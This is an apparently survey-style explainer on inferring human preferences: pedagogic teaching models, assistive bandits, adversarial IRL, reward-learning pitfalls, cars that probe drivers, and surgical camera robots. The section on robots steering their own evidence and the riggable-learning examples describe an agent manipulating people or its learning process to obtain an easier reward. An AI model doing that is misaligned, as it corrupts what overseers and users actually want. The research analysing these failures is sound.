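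To see how real people behave, Milli and Dragan used Ho and colleagues' recordings of 60 online participants. Each participant crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The other tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned a bonus for their own points. The experimenters told the other group that another person would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that this learner's points would add to their bonus. People in this teaching group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

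Milli and Dragan then computed what each robot would infer. Their model of a pedagogic human adds κ[b'(θ) − b(θ)] to the reward of each step, where b and b' are the literal robot's beliefs before and after the step, θ is the true reward and κ measures how much the human cares about teaching. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot even with people who were teaching, although this difference was not statistically significant. When simulated humans followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one.

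The people in the teaching group evidently behaved in ways that the pedagogic model did not capture. Part of the explanation is that they varied, and the pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal robot at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

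These participants thought they were teaching a person, and the task was tiny, so the data cannot show how people would teach a surgical robot. The data do show that an established model of teaching, tuned to the same kind of data, can be worse than no model of teaching. Milli and Dragan suggest putting less effort into robots that interpret teaching cleverly and more into simple robots that people find easy to teach.

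A robot that expects teaching can be wrong about more because an action's meaning depends on the actions the human didn't take. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that the robot's belief update depends on the human's entire policy. In the grass example, both humans do the same thing when the grass is off limits. The robot misreads the human's choice of the pavement only if it is wrong about what the human would have done if the grass had been fine to walk on.

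### Better predictions, worse inferences

Giving the robot a model that predicts people more accurately does not always help it infer the reward. Milli and Dragan tried a model in which a person mixes literal and pedagogic actions. It predicted the teaching group far better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic model, but the robot that used it inferred the reward no more accurately.

They give a small example in which better prediction makes inference worse. People have goal A or goal B and give one of three demonstrations:

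| | Demonstration 1 | Demonstration 2 | Demonstration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model matches these frequencies exactly. A rival model swaps two of them, so that people with goal B give demonstration 2 with probability 2/3 and demonstration 3 with probability 1/3. The recordings are four times as probable under the exact model as under the rival. But the robot can infer goal B from demonstration 3 under either model, so the rival's error about how often people give that demonstration does no harm.

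Only demonstration 2 leaves doubt about the goal. If the robot considers the goals equally likely at first, the exact model gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after demonstration 2, while the rival model gives 1/3 to A and 2/3 to B. Over the three people who gave this demonstration, the exact model assigns the correct goals a joint probability of (1/2)³ = 0.125, and the rival assigns them (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148. (The paper includes an extra factor of 2/3 in the rival's joint probability, which would reverse the result.) The rival does better because six of the nine people had goal B, so its error happens to compensate for the wrong prior.

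Long tasks make the problem worse. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecified models in IRL, describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model with the right goal but small errors about how the person pursues it might predict fewer, so a developer who picked the model with the better predictions would choose the wrong reward.

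They also simulated inference about Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and leaves it until the last day. A standard IRL model assumes that she is rational apart from random mistakes. After she had waited six days, this model assigned a very high probability to her caring less about finishing than about avoiding the tedium. A model that allowed for procrastination, by letting her give extra weight to the present, never assigned this a high probability. The second model did better because it included the kind of mistake Alice makes. A developer who had not thought of procrastination could not have arrived at that model by observing Alice for more days.

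### People who are still learning what they want

Alice at least knows how much finishing is worth to her. In Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, the human has to discover the reward by experience. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts. In each round of the assistive version:

1. The human suggests an arm, a^H, based on the arms and rewards so far.
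2. The robot sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, a^R, which may be a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and the reward. The robot never sees the reward.

If the human already knows the best arm and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can pull the arm the human has suggested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the total loss then stays finite however long the game lasts. Suppose two arms have average rewards that differ by 1 point, and the human suggests the better one 70% of the time. Their bound on the total loss is 1/(√0.7 − √0.3)², or about 12 points.

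The same robot can fail permanently with a human who is learning. Suppose a surgeon's usual camera setting gives a good view 40% of the time, and a new setting would do so 80% of the time. She doesn't know this, and initially estimates 50% for the new setting, as if she had seen it work once and fail once. She always asks for the setting that looks best so far. If the new setting fails on its first use, which happens one time in five, her estimate drops to 33% and she returns to the old setting. A robot that gives her whatever she requests most will soon use only the old setting, so she never sees the new one again. From then on, they get an average of 0.4 fewer good views per decision than they would with the new setting.

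A robot that knew the human was learning could bring back the new setting from time to time. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of exploration works if the human suggests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other. The robot tries every arm infinitely often but at a falling rate, and otherwise follows the human's most frequent suggestion. The average loss per round then goes to zero. In surgery, this exploration would need the same care as any other test on patients.

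A human who learns badly alone can be an excellent partner for a robot. A human following the "win-stay, lose-shift" rule suggests the last arm again if it gave a reward and a different one if it didn't. Without the robot, this human never stops making mistakes. But if every reward is 0 or 1, the robot can infer exactly what the last reward was from the human's next suggestion. It can then play as well as if it had seen the rewards itself.

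Chan and colleagues trained robots to assist simulated humans in a bandit problem with four arms and 50 rounds. The table gives the change in total reward compared with the human playing alone.

| How the human learns | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes the human already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best arm so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
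| Picks each arm with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms it is unsure about, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Even a robot trained with the correct model lowered the near-optimal human's reward, because the training found only approximately optimal robots. A wrong model of learning could also do harm, as when a robot trained for the near-optimal human lowered the win-stay, lose-shift human's reward by 2.21 points. But a robot trained for someone who usually picks the best arm so far helped all four humans with clear room for improvement. That robot is a reasonable first choice for a designer who doesn't know how people learn, though the evidence covers only these strategies.

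In a variant where the robot either acts or lets the human act, the trained robot first tried the arms so that the human could learn about them, then watched which arm the human chose, and finally pulled that arm itself. A robot trained for a human who already knew the best arm skipped the first stage.

Chan later criticised the work in *summarizing and reviewing my earliest ml research paper*. He still thinks it is important to model people who are learning, but worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting. He found it obvious in hindsight that an informative human can be a better partner than a skilled one. He would have preferred a simple application with real human data, and notes that training a neural network on simulated humans avoids the question of how to model a real person's learning. The criticism is fair. A single possible case proves that the robot that follows the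 most frequent suggestion can fail, so that result needs no human data, but the size of the gains depends entirely on the simulated strategies.

A follow-up paper, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021), studies a setting where the robot can see the rewards and the human is risk-averse. A robot that models the risk aversion can correct for it and choose better than the human would. This assumes that risk aversion is a mistake. If the human actually prefers a safe option, the correction overrides that preference.

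### Wrong expectations of the robot

As in the traction example, people respond to the policy they expect from the robot, and a program that assumes they know the robot's actual policy will mistake the effects of wrong expectations for preferences. Ordinary experience may not correct these expectations. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) points out that a self-driving car on an empty motorway keeps to its lane at the speed limit whether it is aggressive or defensive. Someone who has mostly seen the car in those conditions has little idea what it will do in a tight merge.

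Huang and colleagues reverse the usual direction of IRL, so that the human infers the robot's reward from its behaviour. The robot chooses traffic situations that would teach the human most about its priorities, and then drives as it normally would in them. To choose well, it needs a model of how people draw inferences. An exact learner rules out every reward under which the observed route would not be the best one. A person may fail to notice that a route is slightly worse than the best, so Huang and colleagues also consider approximate learners, for whom

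P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(−λ d(ξ_θ, ξ)).

Here ξ is the observed route, ξ_θ is the best route for the reward θ, and d measures how different the two are, either in reward or in where the car goes. Suppose the human thinks the car is equally likely to be aggressive or defensive, then sees it brake to merge behind another vehicle. An exact learner becomes certain that the car is defensive. If λd = 1 for the aggressive car, an approximate learner raises its probability that the car is defensive only to 0.73, and reaches 0.95 after three such examples.

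In a user study, people who saw examples chosen for one of the approximate learners predicted the car's behaviour in new situations significantly better than people who saw examples chosen for the exact learner. Examples chosen for the other approximate learners worked no better than those chosen for the exact one. Modelling a person's errors can therefore help, but only with the right model of the errors. People also predicted better when the examples covered all the car's strategies, such as cutting in and merging behind.

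The robot has to balance teaching the human against its other work. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) treats a repeated task as a game in which the robot leads and the human follows. The human updates their reward estimates after seeing the results of both players' actions, and the robot decides whether to reveal what it can do or to get the most reward it can from the human's current habits. If revealing an ability loses 1 point now and gains half a point in each later round, it raises the total score when more than two rounds follow.

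Repeated practice can bring people's behaviour close to the theory. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023), people played continuous games against machines that adapted within or between trials. They reached equilibria that game theory predicts, and the machine's algorithm determined which one. One algorithm led people to the outcome best for the machine, although they were still responding optimally to the costs they perceived.

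These results support the assumption that people eventually respond well to a robot, at least in simple games with frequent feedback. But this adaptation also makes people's behaviour harder to interpret, because a program that ignores the robot will make its largest errors about the people who adapt best to the robot.

### Opponents who hide their goals

In an assistance game, both players receive the same reward. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies the opposite case, in which the human attacks a computer network and the robot defends it. The attacker's goal, θ, may be to get payment details or to reach a computer that controls machinery, and only the attacker knows which. At every step the attacker earns r(s, a^H, a^R, s'; θ) and the defender earns −r. Both see the state and each other's past actions, but neither sees the rewards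 during the game.

The value of the game satisfies

v(s, b) = max_π^H min_π^R E[ r(s, a^H, a^R, s'; θ) + γ v(s', b') ],

where b'(θ) ∝ π^H(a^H | s, θ) b(θ).

This resembles planning with a belief, except that the attacker chooses π^H partly to control what its actions reveal. The defender doesn't know π^H, so it can't compute b'.

In a two-round game, an attacker wants one of two servers, each with probability 1/2. In each round, it attacks one server and the defender guards one. The attacker earns 1 point for a successful attack on the server it wants and 0 otherwise. A defender running ordinary IRL assumes that the first attack reveals the target, so it guards that server in the second round. The attacker can exploit this by first attacking the server it doesn't want, then taking the other one unopposed, for a total of 1 point.

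If the defender ignored the first attack and guarded at random, the attacker could attack the server it wants twice and again earn 1 on average. The defender's best policy is to respond to the first attack by guarding the same server with 75% probability. The attacker then earns 0.75 in total whether its first attack is honest (0.5 + 0.25) or misleading (0 + 0.75). The attacker's best reply is to make its first attack at random, which reveals nothing, so a correct Bayesian belief would stay at 1/2. The defender must still respond to the attack, because otherwise the attacker would earn more by attacking honestly.

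Zhang and colleagues find such policies by solving an auxiliary "dual game". The defender keeps a vector with one number for each possible goal, instead of a belief, and updates this vector using only the attacker's actions and the resulting states. Exact solutions are impractical because beliefs and vectors vary continuously, so the algorithm uses linear programming to compute values at selected points and interpolates between them.

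Zhang and colleagues tested their defender on random attack graphs, which map how one successful break-in makes others possible. The graphs had 6 to 10 nodes, and the largest gave each player 676 possible actions. Attackers earned less against this defender than against one using multi-agent IRL, which learns from past attacks and then treats the inferred goal as fixed. That baseline was at a disadvantage here because it suits opponents whose goals stay the same. Zhang and colleagues think their defender did better because an attacker must eventually stop misleading it and go after the real target. The two-round attacker also has to go after its real target in its last round.

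A robot does worse when it distrusts an honest human. If a colleague uses the first round to point out the server that needs protection, a defender that still follows the 75% rule leaves that server open a quarter of the time. Most people who work with robots fall somewhere between perfect allies and pure opponents. A surgeon, for example, may share most of a hospital's goals but not its wish for shorter operations. A robot for such a setting would have to infer both what the goals are and how far they overlap.

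### When the robot steers its own evidence

A robot with a wrong model can also influence what it learns through its choice of policy. In the camera example, a program that leaves out the robot's policy infers that cutting is worth 2 to the surgeon if the camera always holds steady, and −2 if it always follows her instrument.

This becomes dangerous if the robot can score higher under one inferred preference than another. Suppose its developers score it on how well it serves the inferred preference. If the surgeon seems to like cutting, the robot has to prepare instruments and scores 1 per decision. If she seems to dislike cutting, it only has to stay out of her way and scores 2. The robot can double its score by following her instrument until the program infers that she dislikes cutting.

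A robot that planned with the same faulty model would not do this deliberately, because the model predicts that the camera has no effect on her choices. But reinforcement learning could still find the strategy by trial and error, since following the instrument leads to higher scores.

A Bayesian learner with a correct model includes the robot's policy in the probability of each human action. Before the human acts, the expected value of its next belief is

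Σ_a P(a | π^R) b'(θ) = Σ_a b(θ) π^H(a | π^R, θ) = b(θ),

because the denominator in Bayes' rule cancels P(a | π^R) and the human's action probabilities sum to 1. The expected belief therefore equals the current one, whatever the robot does. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.8 to the surgeon who prefers a steady camera and 0.2 to the one with reversed payoffs. If it announces that it will hold steady, it expects a cut 73% of the time, which would raise the 0.8 to 0.97. It expects her to wait 27% of the time, which would lower it to 0.35. The average is still 0.8. If the robot announces that it will follow, the meanings of cutting and waiting swap, and the average is again 0.8. It can choose how much to learn but not which way its belief will move on average.

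An incorrect model of the human breaks this property. In the grass example, a pedagogic robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the grass is allowed. A literal human takes the pavement 75% of the time, which lowers the belief to 0, and takes the grass 25% of the time, which raises it to 1. The average belief after a demonstration is 0.25, so asking for a demonstration tends to move the robot towards believing that the grass is off limits.

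Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward while already trying to maximise it. They call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function that it ends up with. They call it uninfluenceable if the correct reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change:

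P(θ | h) = Σ_μ P(θ | μ) P(μ | h),

where h is the history of actions and observations and μ is a possible environment. The correct Bayesian learner in the camera example is uninfluenceable, provided that the surgeon's payoffs do not themselves change in response to the robot. The program that leaves out the robot's policy is riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as settling the matter. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the reward. Even if asking the mother lost the child a point under either career, the child would still ask her, for a total of 9 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the rewards are suitably relabeled, every riggable process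 can lead the agent to accept less of every possible reward.

Removing the average shift is not enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the flip, it can switch its goal to making its opponent win. The reward function is still equally likely to favour white or black, so the process is not riggable. But the program will switch its goal, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

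Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid containing both parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Agents lose 0.1 points per step. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and if it has no answer, it averages the two rewards. The other agent treats whatever the mother would say if asked as the correct answer, which makes its learning uninfluenceable. The last two columns give both agents' scores according to the mother's answer.

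| What the agent knows in advance | Standard agent's own score | Standard agent's true score | Uninfluenceable agent's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing: all four pairs of answers are equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because its reward changes only when it hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids both parents and takes the money, because asking would leave it with the less rewarding career. In the third row, it asks the father because he is nearer, although his answer may differ from the mother's.

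Armstrong and colleagues show that a designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the reward as what the process would have learned if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. This stops the agent from influencing the result but doesn't make it accurate. Suppose the camera program always draws the conclusion it would have drawn if the camera had been steady half the time. The robot can no longer influence the conclusion, which is always that the surgeon is indifferent to cutting. Only a correct model of how she responds would solve both problems.

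Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence those people. Fixing the process in advance conflicts with human oversight, because the developer can no longer correct a mistaken model of the human.

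## Tests in driving and surgery

Programs simulated most of the humans in the experiments so far. Researchers have also tested some of these ideas with real drivers and, less directly, with a surgeon operating on a model of the human body.

### A car that tests the driver beside it

A driver stuck behind a robot car going 20 metres per second (m/s) has to drive at that speed, even if they would prefer 30 m/s. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) simulates drivers with an unknown preferred speed. A robot car that only watches these drivers infers that they prefer the speed it is driving, but one that tests their reactions can identify those who prefer to go faster. When it finds a driver who prefers more than 23 m/s, it slows down beside a wide gap in the next lane, and the driver moves over.

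This work follows experiments in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), which gave a car a model of how drivers respond to it, with a reward function learned by IRL. The car merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that they would go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. A user study suggested that real drivers reacted in the intended way.

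That car used one reward function for the driver. In a second paper, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State*, let the car find out which of two reward functions applies. Here θ is either "attentive" or "distracted", and the car repeats this loop:

1. It starts with a belief b(θ) about the driver.
2. It considers a plan a^R for the next few moments. For each θ, it predicts the driver's best response, a^H∗(a^R; θ) = argmax R^H(s, a^R, a^H; θ), where R^H is the driver's total reward over those moments.
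3. It scores the plan by its expected result across both values of θ, then adjusts the plan to improve the score.
4. It carries out the start of the best plan and observes what the driver does.
5. It updates its belief by b'(θ) ∝ b(θ) P(a^H | s, a^R, θ), treating the driver as Boltzmann-rational, and plans again.

To adjust the plan in step 3, the car has to know how the driver's best response changes with it. At the best response, a small change in the driver's action makes no difference to R^H, so its derivative with respect to a^H is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

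∂a^H∗/∂a^R = −(∂²R^H/∂(a^H)²)⁻¹ ∂²R^H/∂a^H∂a^R.

In an invented example, the robot car moves m metres into the driver's lane, and the driver chooses a speed v. The driver's reward is −(v − 30)² − 2wmv, where w measures how much they slow down for the robot car. Their best speed is 30 − wm, and the formula gives a slope of −w. Suppose w is 5 for an attentive driver and 1 for a distracted one, and both typically miss their best speed by about 2 m/s (η = 1/8).

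If the robot car stays in its lane, the attentive and distracted drivers both aim for 30 m/s, so the robot learns nothing. If it moves in by one metre, the attentive driver aims for 25 m/s and the distracted one for 29 m/s. Observing 25 m/s then raises the probability that the driver is attentive from 0.5 to 0.88. If the robot moves in by only half a metre, the attentive driver's best speed is 27.5 m/s, and observing that speed raises the probability only to 0.62.

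### What the car is paid to learn

Sadigh and colleagues reward the car for learning about the driver. The score for each step is

H(b) − H(b') + λ r_goal,

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, r_goal is the reward for driving well, and λ sets the balance. Moving in by a metre is expected to reduce the entropy from 0.69 to 0.37, a gain of about 0.33. If it also loses the car 0.2 points of driving reward, the car does it at λ = 1 but not at λ = 2.

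This differs from an assistance game, in which information is valuable only if it can change what the robot does. A car with an entropy bonus may nudge a driver even when the driver's attentiveness doesn't affect the car's route. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment and do not claim that their method solves the full planning problem better.

The driving experiment covered three manoeuvres: nudging into the next lane, braking in front of a driver, and inching into a junction. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove attentively and while playing a phone game, and in each case encountered both a car that probed and one that only updated its belief passively. The order of the four conditions varied.

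Averaged over both kinds of car, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 when the driver was paying attention and 0.34 when the driver was playing the game. The probing car was significantly more accurate than the passive one in both cases. It also acted on what it learned, returning to its own lane, braking less or backing out of the junction when a distracted driver failed to react.

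Eight young drivers in a simulator are enough to show that the method can work with people, but not how often it would work on a road. The car also only had to tell two conditions apart, and the experimenters had made them very different. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask whether people mind being probed, and that they assumed θ stays fixed, although a defensive driver might become more aggressive after a robot car cuts in.

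Another problem is that the model probably misrepresents distraction. Sadigh and colleagues learned one reward function from demonstrations in a simulator where robot cars followed fixed routes. They made the second by changing the weight on avoiding collisions by hand, so the "distracted" driver cares less about crashing. But people playing a phone game presumably still care about crashing and haven't seen the other car. The model is good enough to sort drivers into two groups, but a car that took the inferred reward literally could fail to sound its horn when that would help, because a horn does little to influence a driver who doesn't mind a collision.

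Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) combined the two lines of work in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*. They report that accounting for drivers' reactions in planning was more efficient than treating drivers as moving obstacles, and that probing improved efficiency further.

### Following, or responding at the same time

In step 2, the driver responds to the robot's whole plan as if they already knew it. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as solving the driving game approximately, by treating it as a Stackelberg game with the robot as leader. The assumption is reasonable if the car moves gradually and the driver has time to see where it is going, but less so if both have to choose at once.

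Suppose a robot car can merge in front of a human driver or wait. If it merges and the human brakes, the car gains 2 points and the human loses 1. If it merges and the human keeps going, they nearly collide and each loses 10. If the car waits, it scores 0, and the human scores 0 for continuing or loses 1 for braking.

A human who sees the car start to merge will brake, because losing 1 point is better than losing 10. The car should therefore merge to gain 2 points. If both choose at once, there are three Nash equilibria: the car merges and the human brakes, the car waits and the human keeps going, or the car merges 10% of the time and the human brakes five times in six. The car cannot count on the first equilibrium. If drivers who fail to notice the car in time keep going, merging has a positive expected value only when more than five drivers in six notice.

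The assumption also changes what the car infers. Suppose it merges and the human keeps going. Beforehand, the car considered it equally likely that the human was a cautious driver, who loses 10 in a near-collision, or a reckless one, who loses only 1. With η = 1, a cautious driver who had seen the car merge would keep going about once in 8,000 times, and a reckless one half the time. A car that assumes the human saw it merge therefore assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to "reckless". But if the human chose at the same moment as the car and gave a merge only a 10% chance, a cautious driver would keep going 50% of the time and a reckless one 71%, so the probability of "reckless" rises only to 59%.

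Engineers often decide in advance who leads. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), a binary input sets whether the robot car is the leader or the follower. If the follower has several equally good responses, the controller assumes the one that is best for the leader. That could be dangerous in the merging example. The reckless driver loses 1 point whether they brake or not, so the controller would predict braking and a gain of 2 points. If the driver brakes only half the time, merging loses 4 points on average.

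*Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) treats the structure of the game as something to measure in recordings of real vehicles. It describes earlier controllers that estimate another driver's aggressiveness or strategy during an encounter, and one that infers from the cars' movements who is leading during a forced merge. For all of these controllers, the engineer chose the type of game beforehand.

Even when the human does follow, the leader's plan can depend on a belief about the human that changes during the interaction. *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025) examines when a Stackelberg plan remains optimal if the leader revises its model of the follower before the game ends. The question applies to any car that updates its belief while merging. Planning as a leader is also harder to compute. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025)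 points out that the robot has to solve the human's optimisation problem inside its own.

A leader can also take advantage of people. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that cars are becoming more aggressive as their designers adopt game-theoretic planning, and proposes a formal measure of courtesy. In the merging example, the car would wait if it gave each point the human lost more than twice the weight of one of its own. The paper also found that courtesy helps explain how people drive. This affects what a car can infer from their behavior, because someone who brakes to let it in may be polite rather than afraid of a collision.

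### Inferring what two drivers want from their merges

The probing car controls its own driving and infers the reward of one human driver. In recordings of ordinary traffic, people drive both vehicles, so a method must infer both drivers' goals at once. Control engineers call this problem an inverse dynamic game, and they usually describe drivers as minimising costs instead of maximising rewards.

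*Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended maximum entropy IRL to several players who move continuously. It gives separate methods for players who cooperate, players who each commit to a whole sequence of actions in advance (an open-loop Nash equilibrium), and players who keep reacting to the current state (a feedback Nash equilibrium). Two drivers who adjust to each other throughout a merge are closer to the feedback case.

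Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, also assume feedback, but allow for mistakes. Let Q̄^i(s, a^i) be the expected cost of driver i's action, averaged over what the other driver might do, including all later costs. In their equilibrium, each driver's policy satisfies

π^i(a^i | s) ∝ exp(−Q̄^i(s, a^i)).

This is a quantal response equilibrium for a game with many steps and continuous actions. If the cars' movements follow linear equations and the costs are quadratic, each policy is a normal distribution that a program can compute exactly. For other games, Mehr and colleagues approximate the solution repeatedly.

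Each driver's cost is a weighted sum of features, such as acceleration or closeness to the other car. The program infers the weights as follows:

1. It guesses weights w^i for both drivers, computes the equilibrium and simulates many merges.
2. For one driver, it compares the average features in the recordings, f_rec, with those in the simulation, f_sim, and sets w^i ← w^i − β(f_rec − f_sim), where β is a small step size.
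3. It computes the equilibrium again, because the other driver would respond to the change, and then updates that driver's weights in the same way.
4. It repeats the process until the weights settle.

For example, suppose the closeness feature averages 0.5 in the simulation but 0.2 in the recordings. The simulated driver gets too close, so with β = 0.1 the program raises the weight on closeness by 0.03. If the other driver's policy stayed fixed, this would be the usual maximum-entropy update for one agent.

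Mehr and colleagues first tested their game-theoretic method on two or three simulated agents whose paths crossed. They compared it with a single-agent baseline that treats the other agents as obstacles. In the two-agent tests, their method reproduced every feature more accurately. For the feature that penalises getting close, the difference between the learned and true behaviour (measured as KL divergence) was 0.04 to 0.06, compared with 1.1 to 1.8 for the baseline. With three agents, the baseline predicted control effort better in one of two tasks. The tests favour the game-theoretic method because the demonstrations came from the same equilibrium that it assumes.

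For the second test, Mehr and colleagues took 87 real merges on one motorway slip road in China from a public collection of traffic recordings. The merges lasted 6.3 seconds on average. They treated the car in front as an obstacle and assumed that the merging driver and the driver behind were in equilibrium. They also fitted the parameters of the intelligent driver model, a formula that traffic engineers designed by hand, to the same data and tested it.

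| | Recorded | Mehr and colleagues | Driver model | Single-agent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of merging car (m/s) | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.88 | 2.95 |
| Speed of car behind (m/s) | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Distance to car in front (m) | 7.77 | 7.44 | 7.95 | 8.04 |
| Distance to car behind (m) | 7.45 | 8.72 | 6.84 | 7.01 |

Mehr and colleagues' game-theoretic method predicted positions significantly better than the baseline and about as well as the driver model. It also predicted both speeds most accurately, but the baseline was more accurate than it on both distances. The gap to the car behind shows most clearly how two drivers negotiate a merge, and the game-theoretic method got it wrong by 1.27 metres, compared with 0.44 metres for the baseline. Mehr and colleagues think distances are subject to more uncertainty, but the result still leaves it unclear how much of the improvement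 comes from modelling the negotiation.

All the drivers in those recordings were people responding to people, and they might treat a robot car differently.

*Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) addresses another weakness of this approach by estimating the noise in the system along with each player's costs. Noise matters because a driver might leave a large gap either out of caution or because they know their braking is imprecise. The paper describes the multi-player version of this estimation problem as largely unexplored.

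*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) uses a better comparison for judging whether the game itself matters. In its main model, the drivers are in a Nash equilibrium. In one alternative, each driver plans around predictions of the others and assumes that they will not react. In the other, all drivers minimise their total cost as a team. All three use the same equations of motion, costs and solver, so any difference in their predictions comes from how the drivers' plans depend on each other. Mehr and colleagues' comparison was less controlled, because in the simulated tests their baseline used a different solver and worked on shorter pieces of each trajectory.

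### A camera robot that learned from operations

In keyhole surgery, the surgeon works through small openings and sees through a camera that an assistant holds. Some existing robots let the surgeon steer the camera, which adds to their workload. Others follow simple rules, such as keeping the instrument tips in view. Wagner, Bihlmaier and colleagues (2021), in *A learning robot for cognitive camera control in minimally invasive surgery*, built a robot that learns where to point the camera at each stage of an operation.

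One surgeon repeatedly removed part of the rectum from a life-sized model of the abdomen. In the first 20 operations, a human assistant held the camera and no robot took part. Wagner and colleagues recorded the video and the positions of the camera and instruments. A surgical expert then labelled the images with the step of the operation and rated each view. A view was good if the important region was in the centre and the surgeon could work comfortably, and poor if that region was missing and the surgeon could not continue.

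A program learned to predict these ratings from the positions of the camera and instruments. During an operation, the robot rated nearby camera positions and moved towards a better one. If the surgeon disliked the view, he could move the camera by hand or with a touch display. A second expert rated the views during the robot's operations, which provided data for further training.

So the robot learned a kind of reward function from an expert's ratings, not from the surgeon's behaviour. It did not copy the movements of either the assistant or the surgeon.

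The table shows results for one type of robot arm, trained on three different sets of recordings.

| | Trained on human assistance | Trained on another robot's operations | Trained on its own earlier operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Average duration (seconds) | 1,704 | 1,406 | 1,197 |
| Views rated good | 38.6% | 49.4% | 56.2% |
| Views rated poor | 7.9% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
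| Time under the robot's control | 62.4% | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Switches to manual control | 21.8 | 10.4 | 14 |

For comparison, the surgeon's last 12 operations with the human assistant took 1,325 seconds on average. The robot clearly did more of the camera work in the second column than in the first, but the fall in duration was not statistically significant, and the last column describes a single operation. The time between the surgeon's takeovers, calculated as duration divided by the number of switches, did not rise steadily either. It was about 78 seconds in the first group, 135 seconds in the second and 86 seconds in the last operation.

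Wagner and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the robot, since the surgeon had already stopped getting faster before the robot arrived. But he had been practising with a human assistant, so he could still learn how to work with a robot, as they acknowledge when they discuss operating time. Such learning could also affect the switches, because a surgeon who has learned to put up with an off-centre picture will correct the camera less often, even if he likes the view no better than before.

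The change in zooming is easier to credit to the robot. At first it never zoomed, so the surgeon had to zoom by hand. After training on recordings that included those corrections, it zoomed in by itself. It learned from the corrections only through the recorded positions and the expert's ratings. Wagner and colleagues would like future versions to learn from them directly, which would also remove the need for a second expert in the room.

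### Robots that copy surgical actions

Other systems learn actions instead of ratings. *3D Perception based Imitation Learning under Limited Demonstration for Laparoscope Control* (2022) trains a camera robot from a few demonstrations. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tests general imitation methods on suture following, in which an assistant manages the thread while the surgeon sews. It concludes that imitation learning is feasible for building such an assistant. Suture following resembles the traction and camera control examples because the surgeon's next stitch depends on how the robot handles the thread.

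*SurgVIL* (2026) aims to train surgical robots on a larger scale with openly available videos of operations. It cites SRT-H, a robot for gallbladder surgery that researchers at Johns Hopkins University presented in 2025. SRT-H also learns by imitation and takes instructions in ordinary language. RoboNurse-VLA, a robotic scrub nurse, uses a model that turns images and language into actions.

A robot that copies assistants' actions from recordings doesn't need to know what the surgeon wants, as long as her patients resemble the recorded ones and she responds to the robot as the recorded surgeons did to their assistants. But video doesn't show most of what those surgeons expected their assistants to do next.

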